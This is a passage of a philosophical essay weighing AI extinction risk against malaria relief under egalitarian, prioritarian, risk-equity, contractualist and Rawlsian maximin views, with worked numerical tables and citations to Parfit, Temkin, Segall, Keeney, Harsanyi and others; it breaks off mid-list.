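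## Whether human extinction is bad for equality

A prioritarian judges a future life by how good it is, while a telic egalitarian must also compare it with every other life. People who live much better or much worse than anyone before them would make the world more unequal. Human extinction would prevent that increase in inequality, so it might look like an improvement in that one respect.

### Levelling down to nobody

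Telic egalitarians believe that removing an inequality is better in one respect even when it harms the better-off and benefits nobody. The levelling-down objection is that such a change does not seem better in any respect, so inequality is not bad in itself.

Huemer (2012) adds in *Against Equality and Priority* that telic egalitarians must see something good even in a change that leaves everyone worse off than the worse-off group was before.

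Human extinction would end inequality among living people, because nobody would be alive. But Parfit thought the natural scope of telic egalitarianism was everyone who ever lives, including Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers. On that view, extinction would not undo the inequality among past people, but it would prevent any inequality that later generations would add.

### Segall's anti-natalist objection

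In *The Future of Equality*, Segall considers a form of egalitarianism on which people have a complaint whenever they are worse off than someone else. If future people will fare better than we do, each of them gives each of us a complaint. Letting humanity flourish would then add complaints, so creating no new life would be better for equality. Segall finds this absurd and concludes that egalitarians need to adapt their view to the future.

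How much inequality human survival adds depends on how we measure inequality. *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change* (Arrhenius 2013) compares a measure that adds up the gaps between all pairs of people with one that averages them. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure in economics, also adjusts for how well off people are on average, so a given gap counts for less among people who are better off. The table applies all three measures to ten people, five at 10 and five at 20, and to those who might come after them.

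| Who comes after the ten | Total of all gaps | Average gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 250 | 5.6 | 0.17 |
| 10 people at 30 | 1,750 | 9.2 | 0.19 |
| 990 people at 30 | 148,750 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| 990 people, half at 10 and half at 50 | 9,999,250 | 20.0 | 0.33 |

If we add up the gaps, survival makes inequality worse in every row. On the other two measures, a short, prosperous future makes inequality worse, but a long one nearly removes it, because the two people in almost every pair are then at the same level. The last row, which resembles a lasting AI dictatorship with a ruling class and a subject class, is worse for equality than extinction on all three measures.

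### How much weight equality can have

Most telic egalitarians are pluralists, who hold that equality is one value among several. *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality* (Gustafsson, 2020) quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who believes that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Temkin would not blind anybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." A pluralist can likewise say that extinction prevents some inequality but is far worse overall than survival.

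Parfit (2012) did not think this was enough. He thought we should reject a moral theory that is wrong about which facts make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are right. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, answers that the levelling-down objection depends on a person-affecting view, roughly that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He rejects that view. Longtermists have a reason to side with him, because the person-affecting view also makes it hard to explain why the absence of future people is bad, since people who never exist are not made worse off. Huemer reports, however, that Parfit thought the objection could stand without the person-affecting view.

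Pluralists also have to say how much equality matters, and Gustafsson shows that they can give it very little weight if they measure inequality by adding up the gaps in well-being between people. Suppose one person is at 2 and everyone else is at 1. In a population of 8 billion, that person's extra unit creates almost 8 billion units of inequality. To avoid saying that levelling down would be better overall, a pluralist must give a unit of inequality less than an eight-billionth of the weight of a unit of well-being. This limit shrinks as the population grows, so Gustafsson concludes that the weight must be zero or arbitrarily close to it.

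This also answers the anti-natalist objection. A future person who is ten units better off than each of the 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far adds 10¹² units of inequality. A life with 100 units of well-being would then make the world worse only if a unit of inequality weighed more than a ten-billionth as much as a unit of well-being. Gustafsson's limit for a population of 10¹¹ is a tenth of that weight. But at such a low weight, equality adds almost nothing to the case for aid either.

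Averaging the gaps, or using the Gini coefficient, avoids Gustafsson's limit, but doing so means giving up Temkin's idea that if it is bad for one person to be worse off than another, it is worse for two people to be in that position.

### Counting relations of equality

Arrhenius proposes positive egalitarianism, the view that relations of equality are good and relations of inequality are bad. He compares a population of two people, at welfare levels 10 and 20, with a population of one person at 10 and 999 at 20. The larger population has 999 unequal pairs but 498,501 equal ones, and Arrhenius thinks it is better from an egalitarian point of view. On this view, extinction is in one way bad for equality, because it prevents all the relations of equality that would exist between future people.

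That loss could be very large. If 10¹⁴ equally well-off people follow the 10¹¹ who have lived so far, survival adds about 500 relations of equality for every relation of inequality. Equality then favours survival unless an unequal relation counts, on average, more than 500 times as much as an equal one. No two lives are exactly equally good, but Arrhenius suggests that rough equality may be enough. The relation between people at welfare levels 9 and 10 might have positive value, that between people at 8 and 10 no value, and that between people at 5 and 10 negative value.

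Segall disagrees about the two populations. The person at 10 is worse off than 999 people instead of one, and Segall thinks the equality among those 999 does nothing to make up for this and may emphasise the person's isolation. The same could be true of a child who dies of malaria this year and would be worse off than trillions of later people. Segall also objects that positive egalitarians would probably have to accept the repugnant conclusion in respect of equality. They can reply that equal relations have less value at low levels of wellbeing, and that the total value of equal relations at those levels has an upper limit.

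A limit of that kind seems necessary for lives that are worse than nothing. Arrhenius acknowledges that without such a limit, adding these lives might count as an improvement in one respect if the people living them were equal. A regime that made everyone equally miserable would then be good in one respect. Positive egalitarianism also makes Gustafsson's problem worse, because lowering the one better-off person to everyone else's level creates new relations of equality as well as removing unequal ones.

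### Whose complaints count

Another way to answer Segall's objection is to restrict who can complain. Segall raises the problem that people may have no complaint if they would otherwise never have existed, as on Nebel's rule. This restriction helps when future people would be worse off than we are, but in the anti-natalist objection the complaints belong to people alive now, who exist whatever we choose.

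Huemer's main example, like Francis's, adds people at welfare level 1 to a well-off population, but in Huemer's example everyone else also rises from 101 to 102. Huemer thinks the larger population is better despite its inequality, though he concedes that an egalitarian might put little weight on comparisons between populations of different sizes.

Otsuka (2017), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off...*, imagines that you are going to adopt twins, one of whom will be Beth. If you choose the first option, Beth will live to 50 and her twin will be Ann, who will live to 71. If you choose the second, Beth will live to 70 and her twin will be Cathy, who will live to 50. Otsuka chooses the second, although it contains one year less of life in total. Beth exists either way and could complain of losing twenty years under the first option, whereas Ann has no claim to be born.

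On this approach, we have no complaint about better-off descendants, because their existence does not make us worse off than we could have been. If extinction killed everyone alive, each victim would have a complaint about the years they lost. Otsuka also gives weight to how good a distribution is regardless of who is in it, so the loss of future lives can still matter.

Segall (2024), in *To be (disadvantaged) or not to be?*, attributes these complaints to a view held by Otsuka and Temkin, and replaces them with complaints about being worse off than other people. He scores a population by its prioritarian value minus the complaints of necessary persons, who exist whatever we choose. Beth has a complaint of 21 years against the first option, because she is worse off than Ann. Cathy is worse off than Beth in the second option but has no complaint, because she is not a necessary person.

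Segall's formula gives Otsuka's answer about the twins, but it faces the anti-natalist objection again if it sums complaints over every pair of people. In the twins case, with the square root as g, the first option's prioritarian value is only 0.06 higher, so a weight of 0.003 per year of complaint is enough to favour the second. Now suppose 8 billion people live to 70 and one future person would live to 80. That person adds 8.9 to the prioritarian value but gives each of the 8 billion a ten-year complaint, which at the same weight subtracts 240 million in total. To favour survival, the formula would need to average the complaints or cap their total.

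O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, defends a version of egalitarianism on which it matters that some people are worse off than others who merely could have existed. The article starts from Otsuka's case of two possible people, only one of whom will ever exist. According to Harvard's 2026 summary of the article, Otsuka thought egalitarians could not account for our intuition about the case because the two people never exist together. O'Brien replies that egalitarians fundamentally want to avoid arbitrary inequality, and that this concern extends beyond people who exist at the same time.

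If we extend O'Brien's idea to whole generations, extinction loses its supposed advantage for equality, because people alive now would be worse off than the descendants they could have had, whether or not those descendants were ever born.

### Comparisons with the dead

All these replies assume that inequality between generations matters. *Egalitarianism across Generations* (Schmidt 2024) argues that this assumption is a problem for telic egalitarianism even when nobody's existence is at stake. Suppose three generations have welfare levels of 5, 10 and 80. Equality would improve if the third fell to 60, so its members would then have some reason to make themselves worse off, although this cannot help the dead. The second generation would likewise have some reason to hold the third back. Schmidt reports that Segall thinks levelling down across time is no worse than levelling down among contemporaries,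 and that there is something regrettable about how much worse off Inca peasants were than we are.

Schmidt's next example is harder to accept. The third generation now has two halves of equal size.

| Outcome | First generation | Second generation | Third generation, worse-off half | Third generation, better-off half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

The second outcome harms the worse-off half of the living and doubles the gap between them and their contemporaries. But if each generation has two people, the total of all gaps falls from 620 to 560, because the people it harms were so far above past generations. By the Gini coefficient, the second outcome is slightly less equal (0.549 rather than 0.544), but adding one more past generation at 5 makes it the more equal of the two. If there are enough poor people in the past, concern for them can outweigh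 concern for the poor who are alive.

This has the odd consequence that whether aid reduces inequality depends on how many better-off people will live in the future. Making one person slightly better off widens the gap with everyone below and narrows the gap with everyone above, so total inequality falls only if more people are above than below. Suppose that 60 billion of the 100 billion humans so far were worse off than someone who lives on $2 a day now. Helping that person increases total inequality if humanity is about to die out, but reduces it if trillions of better-off people are still to come.

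Another of Schmidt's examples compares two patterns across four generations. In the first, half of each generation is at level 10 and half is at level 5. In the second, whole generations alternate between 5 and 10. The second pattern has no inequality among contemporaries and seems better to an egalitarian. But both patterns contain the same number of people at each level, so every measure ranks them equally.

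Egalitarians could give less weight to comparisons between distant generations. Schmidt tests this with a case in which our generation has a well-being of 10,000, the next has 10,020 and a very distant one has 11. In the alternative, ours has 10,010, the next still has 10,020 and the distant one has 1. If the distant generation is so far away that comparisons with it get no weight, the alternative counts as more equal because the gap between the first two generations shrinks from 20 to 10, even though the worst-off people fall from 11 to 1.

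Egalitarians could also ignore other generations, but then they need to explain why when a person is born matters but where doesn't. If they instead compare us only with living and future people, we still have a reason to hold back successors who would be better off than us.

Schmidt calls his final criticism the Infectiousness Objection. Cases such as Nagel's parent made telic egalitarianism seem attractive. But if everyone who ever lives counts equally, the comparison between the parent's two children hardly matters next to the billions of comparisons with other people. Likewise, the differences in life expectancy within Japan that Japanese health officials want to reduce would hardly matter.

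### Keeping other reasons to reduce inequality

Schmidt does not conclude that egalitarians should stop caring about unequal shares. He builds on O'Neill's *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, which argues that we must know why inequality is bad before we can tell between whom it matters.

Some of Schmidt's reasons are instrumental. One is that money is more useful to the poor. He cites evidence that each doubling of income raises life satisfaction by around 0.3 points, which fits η = 1. Inequality may also damage health, trust and political institutions, though researchers dispute how much of the correlation is causal. Other reasons are relational. Large gaps in wealth can give some people power over others, or more political influence.

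These reasons explain why inequality among contemporaries matters more than inequality with the dead. We cannot send money to Inca peasants or have power over them. But the reasons apply to inequality within future generations, which analysts overlook when they consider only average consumption.

Relational egalitarians say little about extinction. If they want only to prevent domination, extinction would achieve that, since no one would be left to dominate anyone. But if they also want people to live together as equals, extinction would make that impossible. Schmidt describes relational egalitarianism in both ways but does not discuss extinction.

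### A death toll that falls on everyone

A catastrophe that killed everyone on the same day would leave their lives unequal, because they would die at different ages. The table uses the earlier lifetime figures for people who live on $2 or $100 a day. The two older people are at the end of their lives in either case.

| Person | Lifetime well-being if everyone dies now | Lifetime well-being without the catastrophe |
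|---|---|---|
| Two-year-old on $2 a day | 1.4 | 42 |
| Two-year-old on $100 a day | 9.2 | 368 |
| 60-year-old on $2 a day | 42 | 42 |
| 80-year-old on $100 a day | 368 | 368 |
| **Total of all gaps** | 1,133 | 1,304 |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The sum of all the gaps in well-being falls, mainly because the richer child loses so much. The Gini coefficient rises sharply because one of the four people has had most of the well-being. Whether it is fairer for everyone to face the same risk of death is a separate question, because it concerns people's chances rather than how their lives compare.

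Preventing extinction has a tiny effect on the people alive now compared with its effect on later generations. If we measure inequality by adding up the gaps in well-being between people, preventing extinction increases it whenever later people are better or worse off than earlier ones. Aid reduces inequality as long as most people who ever live are better off than the recipients, so under these conditions aid is better for equality.

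Averaging the gaps can reverse this. On the earlier figures, $1 billion spent on nets saves 250,000 children and raises each one's lifetime well-being by about 40 units. This narrows the average gap by at most 0.0002 units if humanity dies out and by about 0.0000002 if 10¹⁴ people follow. With a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, the expected reduction is about 0.0000004. The same money spent on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction. If the average gap so far is 20 units and a long, equal future would bring it close to zero, the expected reduction is 0.0002, about 500 times as much. But if future people differed from one another by more than 20 units on average, survival would widen the average gap, and equality would again count against preventing extinction.

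Equality gives less support to work that makes later generations richer without affecting whether they exist. In *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, Stefansson (2021) imagines a near-future generation that can accept a slight loss to give a far-future one an enormous gain, when the two would otherwise be equally well off. Doing so creates inequality on any measure that compares the two generations. Preventing an AI takeover that would leave later people far worse off than we are reduces inequality, because it keeps them closer to our level.

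Someone who accepts Schmidt's view has instrumental reasons to help people in extreme poverty, and relational reasons to oppose a future in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else. Neither implies that extinction is bad for equality, so the case for preventing extinction has to rest on the deaths and the lost future lives.

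## Equal risk and shared catastrophe

Human extinction would kill rich and poor together, whereas malaria mostly kills young children in poor places. Some people think a shared risk is fairer than one that falls only on certain groups, which favours fighting malaria. Others think that many deaths at once are worse than the same number scattered over time, which favours preventing extinction.

### Two people and a coin

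Suppose two people will each have a lifetime well-being of 64 if they survive and 4 if they die now. In the shared lottery, a coin toss decides whether both live or both die. In the split lottery, the coin toss decides which one dies. In the fixed lottery, everyone knows in advance that Person 1 will die. The expected number of deaths is one in all three lotteries, and each person has a 50 percent risk of dying in the shared and split lotteries. The table uses the square root as the prioritarian function g.

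| View and what it measures | Shared | Split | Fixed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: expected total | 68 | 68 | 68 | Indifferent |
| Ex ante egalitarian: gap between expected levels | 0 | 0 | 60 | Fixed is worst |
| Ex post egalitarian: expected gap between final levels | 0 | 60 | 60 | Shared is best |
| Ex ante prioritarian: sum of g(expected level) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 10 | Fixed is worst |
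| Ex post prioritarian: expected sum of g(final level) | 10 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Catastrophe-averse: chance that both die | 50% | 0 | 0 | Shared is worst |

Ex post egalitarians prefer the shared lottery, even though it may kill both people, because it never leaves one dead and the other alive. People averse to catastrophes prefer the split lottery because it guarantees a survivor. Ex post prioritarians are indifferent, because on their view a death lowers the value of an outcome by the same amount whether or not anyone else dies. If we leave later generations aside, their view therefore gives no reason to rank an extinction risk above or below the same expected deaths scattered among similar people.

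Some egalitarians care about both prospects and outcomes. Voorhoeve (2021), in *Equality for Prospective People*, describes a view on which it is unfair for someone to have worse prospects, because the "deck is stacked" against them, and also unfair for someone to end up with a worse life. Someone who holds this view would rank the shared lottery first, the split lottery second and the fixed lottery last.

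The right answer may also depend on the harm. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, compares similar lotteries for three people who might eat contaminated food. He suggests that if the worst result is death, a policy analyst may care most about avoiding a catastrophe, whereas if it is a ruinous medical bill, the analyst may care more about the inequality between those who fall ill and those who don't. By the same reasoning, catastrophe aversion seems more fitting for AI that might kill people than for AI that might put them out of work.

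### Keeney's result

Spreading a risk more equally can make a large disaster more likely. Suppose one person has a 50 percent chance of dying and another has a 10 percent chance, and that the two risks are independent. Both die with a probability of 5 percent. If a policy gives each of them a 30 percent risk instead, the expected number of deaths stays at 0.6, but the chance that both die rises to 9 percent. In general, moving an amount δ of risk from a person at p₁ to a person at a lower p₂ changes the chance of a double death by

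δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ),

which is positive as long as the move does not reverse who is at greater risk.

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that anyone who scores outcomes by the number of deaths and prefers more equal risks must be risk-prone about deaths. Such a person would accept some chance of many deaths in return for a better chance of none. Catastrophe aversion is the opposite of being risk-prone about deaths, so it conflicts with this preference for more equal risks.

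A large population of N people could face either the certain death of one unidentified member or an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. With independent risks, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that more than one person does. Keeney's equity condition favours the independent risks. But *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, a reply to Keeney, reports that most people showed catastrophe aversion instead, at least in choices of this kind.

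The survey result need not mean that people are indifferent to fairness. When nobody knows who will die, everyone has the same risk of 1/N, so someone who only wants equal chances has no reason to prefer independent risks. Keeney's condition favours independent risks because a score based on the number of deaths is the same whether or not the victim is known in advance. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler later distinguished fairness in people's risks from fairness in who dies.

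Keeney's proof also assumes independent risks, which an extinction risk is not. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend it to risks with a correlation of ρ, for which

P(both die) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two people's individual risks stay the same, a higher correlation between them always raises the chance that both die. A policy that equalises the risks and also changes their correlation can raise or lower that chance. In one example, two people start with independent risks of one-half and one-quarter, so the probability that both die is one-eighth. After equalisation, each has a risk of three-eighths. The probability that both die falls to zero if they never die together and rises to three-eighths if neither ever dies without the other.

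Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system, which would narrow the gap in risk between good and bad drivers, but a software bug in it could crash every car on the same day. AI that improved medical care in poor countries while adding a small risk of extinction would have the same two effects on a larger scale.

### People's chances or how their lives turn out

As the table shows, ex ante and ex post views disagree about the fixed lottery. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, supports the ex ante side with a case based on work by the philosopher Johann Frick. A million children will die unless they all get one of two vaccines. The first leaves every child with a 1 percent risk of death. The second kills 10,000 children who have a known gene and protects the rest. Ten thousand children die either way, so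 a view based only on final outcomes ranks the two vaccines equally. Most people would choose the first because no child who gets it faces certain death.

Adler defends the ex post side with the maxim that you should do what you know a fully informed adviser with your values would recommend. In the case of Carlie and Dave, a coin toss would leave one at 80 and the other at 20, while the alternative would give both slightly less than 50. A prioritarian knows in advance that an adviser who could see how the coin would land would choose the alternative either way. The maxim is less help in choosing between the shared and split lotteries, because the adviser would recommend the shared lottery if the coin were going to spare both people and the split lottery if it were not.

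As a compromise, Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes scoring each possible outcome by its equally distributed equivalent, as in Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule for discounting, and then averaging the scores. With the square root as g, the shared lottery scores 34 and the split lottery 25, so the rule treats a shared risk of death as less bad than the same expected number of deaths divided among people.

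When everyone shares the same fate, Fleurbaey's rule ranks options by each person's expected well-being. It therefore ranks the shared lottery above a guaranteed 30 for each person, while an ex post prioritarian would choose the 30. One drawback, Adler points out, is that the rule's ranking of two policies can depend on people whom neither policy affects.

### A child at risk from malaria and AI

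Suppose, for illustration, that 160 million poor children each have a 1-in-200 chance of dying from malaria this year, and that all 8 billion people have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Each danger causes 800,000 expected deaths, but malaria is certain to kill about that many people, while AI will almost certainly kill no one but has a small chance of killing everyone.

One of these children faces a total risk of 51 in 10,000 from the two dangers, compared with 1 in 10,000 for someone who lives where there is no malaria. Eliminating the AI risk would help both people but leave the gap between them unchanged, while eliminating malaria would close it. Cutting the child's malaria risk by 2 percent would benefit the child as much as eliminating the AI risk. An ex ante egalitarian would therefore start with malaria. Most ex post egalitarians would too, because malaria kills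 some children while others live to old age.

Catastrophe aversion favours work on AI, and even a slight aversion has a large effect. Suppose the badness of d deaths in a year is dᵃ, where a > 1 means catastrophe aversion. The AI risk is then 10,000^(a−1) times as bad as malaria, which is 2.5 times as bad at a = 1.1 and 100 times at a = 1.5. At a = 0.9, which satisfies Keeney's equity condition, it is only 0.4 times as bad.

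On the earlier baseline, $1 billion saves 80,000 lives in expectation through AI safety and about 182,000 through nets. If the calculation starts from this malaria toll, a value of 1.1 is almost exactly enough to cancel the nets' lead. But it implies that a death in an extinction counts about two and a half times as much as a child's death from malaria, although a victim loses no more when others die too. Bernard and colleagues note that it is not obvious society should be averse to catastrophes at all. The best reason to treat extinction as special is probably the loss of future generations, and anyone who already counts that loss separately would count it twice by including it in catastrophe aversion.

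### Weighing claims one by one

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* argues for funding bednets through the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) by comparing individuals' claims instead of adding them up. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism holds that an act is wrong if we cannot justify it to the people it affects. In his best-known example, a technician is suffering electric shocks during the World Cup final, and the only way to stop them is to interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Millions of viewers would object, but none has a complaint nearly as strong as the technician's, so we should stop the shocks.

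Rethink Priorities applies contractualism to risk by measuring a person's claim mainly by how much an act would improve their prospects. In its main example, Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance. We can eliminate either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would prevent two expected deaths, and helping Amy only half of one, but Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as anyone else's, so contractualism probably favors helping her. Numbers can still matter when claims are close, so contractualists can choose to help 1,000 people who each have a 49 percent risk over one person with a 50 percent risk.

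Suppose $1 billion of nets protects 100 million children and saves 182,000 of them. Each child's risk of death falls by about 1 in 550. On the baseline, the same sum spent on AI safety lowers each person's risk by 1 in 100,000. A child's claim to a net is therefore about 180 times as strong as anyone's claim to the AI work, including that child's own.

Future people hardly affect this comparison, because any particular possible person has only a minute chance of being born. One could reply that we owe a justification to future people in general, whoever they turn out to be. Rethink Priorities answers that most people do not care about justifying themselves to people in the far future. That answer seems weak, because not caring about people does not show that we owe them nothing.

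A more practical objection is that one donor's nets also change each child's risk only slightly. A gift of $5,500 saves one life on average, but before anyone knows where the nets will go, it lowers the risk of each of the 100 million children by 1 in 100 million. Rethink Priorities accepts that the reductions may be small. It compares the gift to choosing children at random to receive nets, and adds that several people will almost certainly benefit.

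The child's claim is still stronger, because $5,500 spent on AI safety lowers each person's risk by only about 1 in 18 billion. But the near-certainty that somebody will benefit does not strengthen any particular child's claim, so an ex ante argument cannot rely on it. The size of the advantage also depends on when we measure it. Once the charity has picked villages with 550 children, each child's risk falls by 1 in 550, and their claims become 33 million times as strong as anyone's claim to the AI work, although the only change is in what people know about where the nets will go.

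Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety would take priority if the risk to people alive now were high enough and money could reduce it enough. If $1 billion cut the risk by 1 in 1,000, a child's claim to a net would be less than twice as strong as each person's claim to the AI work, and the 8 billion weaker claims would plausibly outweigh it. If the same money cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, the child's claim would be 18 times as strong. The claims would be closer in strength than in Amy's case but still far from equal, and the theory has no precise threshold for deciding which should take priority.

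Someone facing a small chance of a fate much worse than death could also have a strong claim to help. Rethink Priorities accepts that cutting one person's risk of 50 years of torture from 0.02 to 0.01 percent could matter more than cutting another's risk of death from 20 to 10 percent. It doubts that AI work often offers such a benefit, because the harm would require a very specific kind of failure.

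Heikkinen reaches a similar conclusion about a donor choosing between cash transfers to about a thousand poor households and research on AI safety. The households would certainly receive a large benefit, while each future person would have only a tiny chance of one. But Heikkinen also follows Frick in treating individual claims as only part of what makes an act right. Otherwise we would have to let any number of unidentified people die to save one identified person. The argument for cash therefore works only if the AI research does not have overwhelmingly higher expected value. Even Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, which gives AI safety research 4,000 times the expected value of bednets, may be too high for the argument to hold.

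### Who creates the risk

An equal risk can still be unfair if the people who bear it neither chose it nor expect to gain from it. Keeney's companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, observes that with projects such as power plants, one group often bears the risk while another gets the benefits. Everyone would bear the risk of extinction from AI, but the developers and investors who create that risk and hope to profit are mostly not poor.

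A health official can justify a vaccine with rare lethal side effects ex ante to every child who receives it, because it improves each child's prospects overall. An AI company can justify the risk it creates to a farmer living on $2 a day in the same way only if the farmer can expect enough of the gains to improve their prospects overall. Otherwise, the farmer has a complaint, which is a reason for the company to reduce the risk or share the benefits. The complaint does not show that a donor should fund AI safety before bednets, because malaria may still be the greater danger to the farmer's children.

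## Maximin and Rawls's principles

Like Scanlon, John Rawls asked what people could justify to one another, but about a society's main institutions instead of single acts. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), first published in 1971, he imagined people choosing principles of justice together from an "original position". They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* defines as a lack of all knowledge of their personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances. Rawls argued that they would choose cautiously and judge institutions by how the worst-off fare under them.

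Writers use "maximin" for three rules. One compares worst outcomes, another compares the worst-off people, and the third compares the worst-off generations. The rules can rank AI risk and poverty in opposite orders.

### The worst possible outcome

Maximin, as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, favours the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Greaves and MacAskill reject this rule in their 2019 draft but argue that it would still support longtermism, because whichever option we choose, the worst possible outcomes are those in which most of the long-run future is terrible or nearly worthless. Someone who followed the rule would therefore care only about avoiding those outcomes.

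That conclusion doesn't follow for a donor. Maximin ignores probabilities, and a gift to AI safety changes only a probability. If $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.099 percent, extinction is still the worst possible outcome whether the donor funds AI safety or buys bednets. The only difference between the two worst cases is that some children live a few years longer before extinction if the donor buys nets. A strict maximin donor who was sure that nets would save someone should therefore buy nets.

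A milder rule, which Mogensen describes in *The good news about just saving*, uses several probability estimates. The donor calculates each option's expected value on every estimate and chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. Suppose the donor takes seriously both a 0.1 percent and a 10 percent risk of extinction, and $1 billion would remove a hundredth of either. The choice then depends on the 10 percent estimate, because both options have their lowest expected value on it. Counting only people now alive, AI safety saves an expected 8 million lives on that estimate and nets save about 182,000. Pessimism about AI favours AI safety under this rule only if spending can reduce the risk on the most pessimistic estimate. If the donor also takes seriously a 20 percent risk that money cannot reduce at all, the choice depends on that estimate instead, and the rule favours nets.

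Rawls recommended maximin only for some risky choices. He thought it plausible when the chooser cannot reliably estimate probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin would secure, and would otherwise risk outcomes that nobody could accept. Arrow reports in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) that Rawls thought great caution reasonable when the quality of a whole life is at stake.

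Neither bed nets nor AI safety secures a minimum for everyone, so these conditions fit a donor's choice badly. They fit better when a society is deciding whether to build a dangerous AI, provided that life without it would be tolerable. Life without it might not be tolerable for someone who lives on $1.95 a day, and then the condition about not caring for further gains fails for the people maximin is supposed to protect.

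Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that maximin is irrational even in ordinary life. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires you to fly out at once. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires you to stay, however small the danger and however much better the job. It would also stop you from ever crossing a street. Harsanyi argued that someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility were nearly certain. Refusing to think about probabilities does not avoid the problem, because your choices still reveal them. If you would rather win $100 if a candidate wins than $100 if she loses, you are treating her chance of winning as at least one-half.

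Harsanyi proposed that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being each member of society and maximise their expected utility, which leads them to favour the highest average utility. Moehler argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018) that the disagreement is moral, not technical. Rawls left probabilities out to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, whereas Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances expresses an ideal of impersonality.

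The two positions are also mathematically closer than they look. Arrow shows that if people behind the veil value a level of well-being U at −U^(−a), increasing a makes them more cautious, and their choices approach maximin as a goes to infinity. With a = γ − 1, this is the prioritarian formula apart from a constant factor. For any finite a, people would therefore give the worst-off a finite weight.

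### The worst-off person

The second rule applies to how people fare once the outcome is settled. Rawls's version is the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. He compared social groups and measured their advantage by "primary goods" such as income, opportunities and the bases of self-respect. We can see what matters in comparing AI risk with global poverty by using the simpler rule, which ranks outcomes by the well-being of the single worst-off person.

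Suppose a donor can either save one child from malaria or prevent an AI regime from ruling a vast future population, and either gift is certain to work. On the earlier figures, the child's lifetime well-being is 42 if saved and 1.4 if not. Future people have a lifetime well-being of 368 without the regime, and nobody else is below 42.

| Life under the AI regime | Lowest level if the donor saves the child | Lowest level if the donor prevents the regime | Maximin favours |
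|---|---|---|---|
| Unfree but comfortable (100) | 42 | 1.4 | Nets |
| Very poor (10) | 10 | 1.4 | Nets |
| Terrible (1) | 1 | 1.4 | AI safety |

The number of people affected makes no difference. In the middle row, the rule favours one child even if the regime would lower 10¹⁴ people from level 368 to level 10. In the bottom row, it would let the child die even if only one person would ever live at level 1.

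The last result changes when the terrible regime is unlikely to arise. If its chance is 0.1 percent, a future person's expected well-being is still about 367.6, while that of a child with a 1-in-200 risk of dying from malaria is about 41.8. Someone who applies maximin to people's prospects should therefore help the child in every row, unless the chance of the terrible regime is above about 89 percent.

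Counting everyone who ever lives causes a different problem. Babies have died within minutes of birth throughout history, so the lowest lifetime level of wellbeing is close to zero whatever a donor does, and maximin ranks all the options equally. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst-off person in each option. Levels of 2, 6 and 7 rank above levels of 2, 5 and 90 because 6 is more than 5, and the third level is ignored. If the same people exist either way, those whom the choice doesn't affect cancel out, so leximin first compares how well off the worst-off affected person is under each option.

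Maximin also gives no reason to want future people to exist, because an extra person cannot raise the level of the worst-off person and may lower it. Someone who applied the rule to everyone who ever lives would rather humanity ended because a generation chose to have no children than continued into a long, happy future containing one life worse than any so far.

Harsanyi objects to this absolute priority with a medical case. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. The difference principle appears to require giving the drug to the second patient. Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for designing institutions and not for a doctor's decisions about individual patients. Harsanyi answered that a health service makes the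 same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked how many people must be involved before different moral principles apply. I know of no convincing answer, and the choice between AI safety and poverty relief is in any case a very large-scale one.

Rawls also defended maximin by arguing that in a real society the fortunes of rich and poor rise together, so maximin would not in practice demand huge sacrifices for tiny gains. Arrow thought this was plainly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He added that if it were true, maximin and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies.

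It is tempting to look for a rule between leximin and finite priority weights. With finite weights, trivial gains to enough well-off people can outweigh a large gain to the worst-off person, which matters when trillions of future people may be well off. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, consider two modest requirements:

- A gain to a worst-off person should outweigh sufficiently small losses to the best-off, however many of them there are.
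- Large enough gains to everyone else should outweigh a small enough loss to one person.

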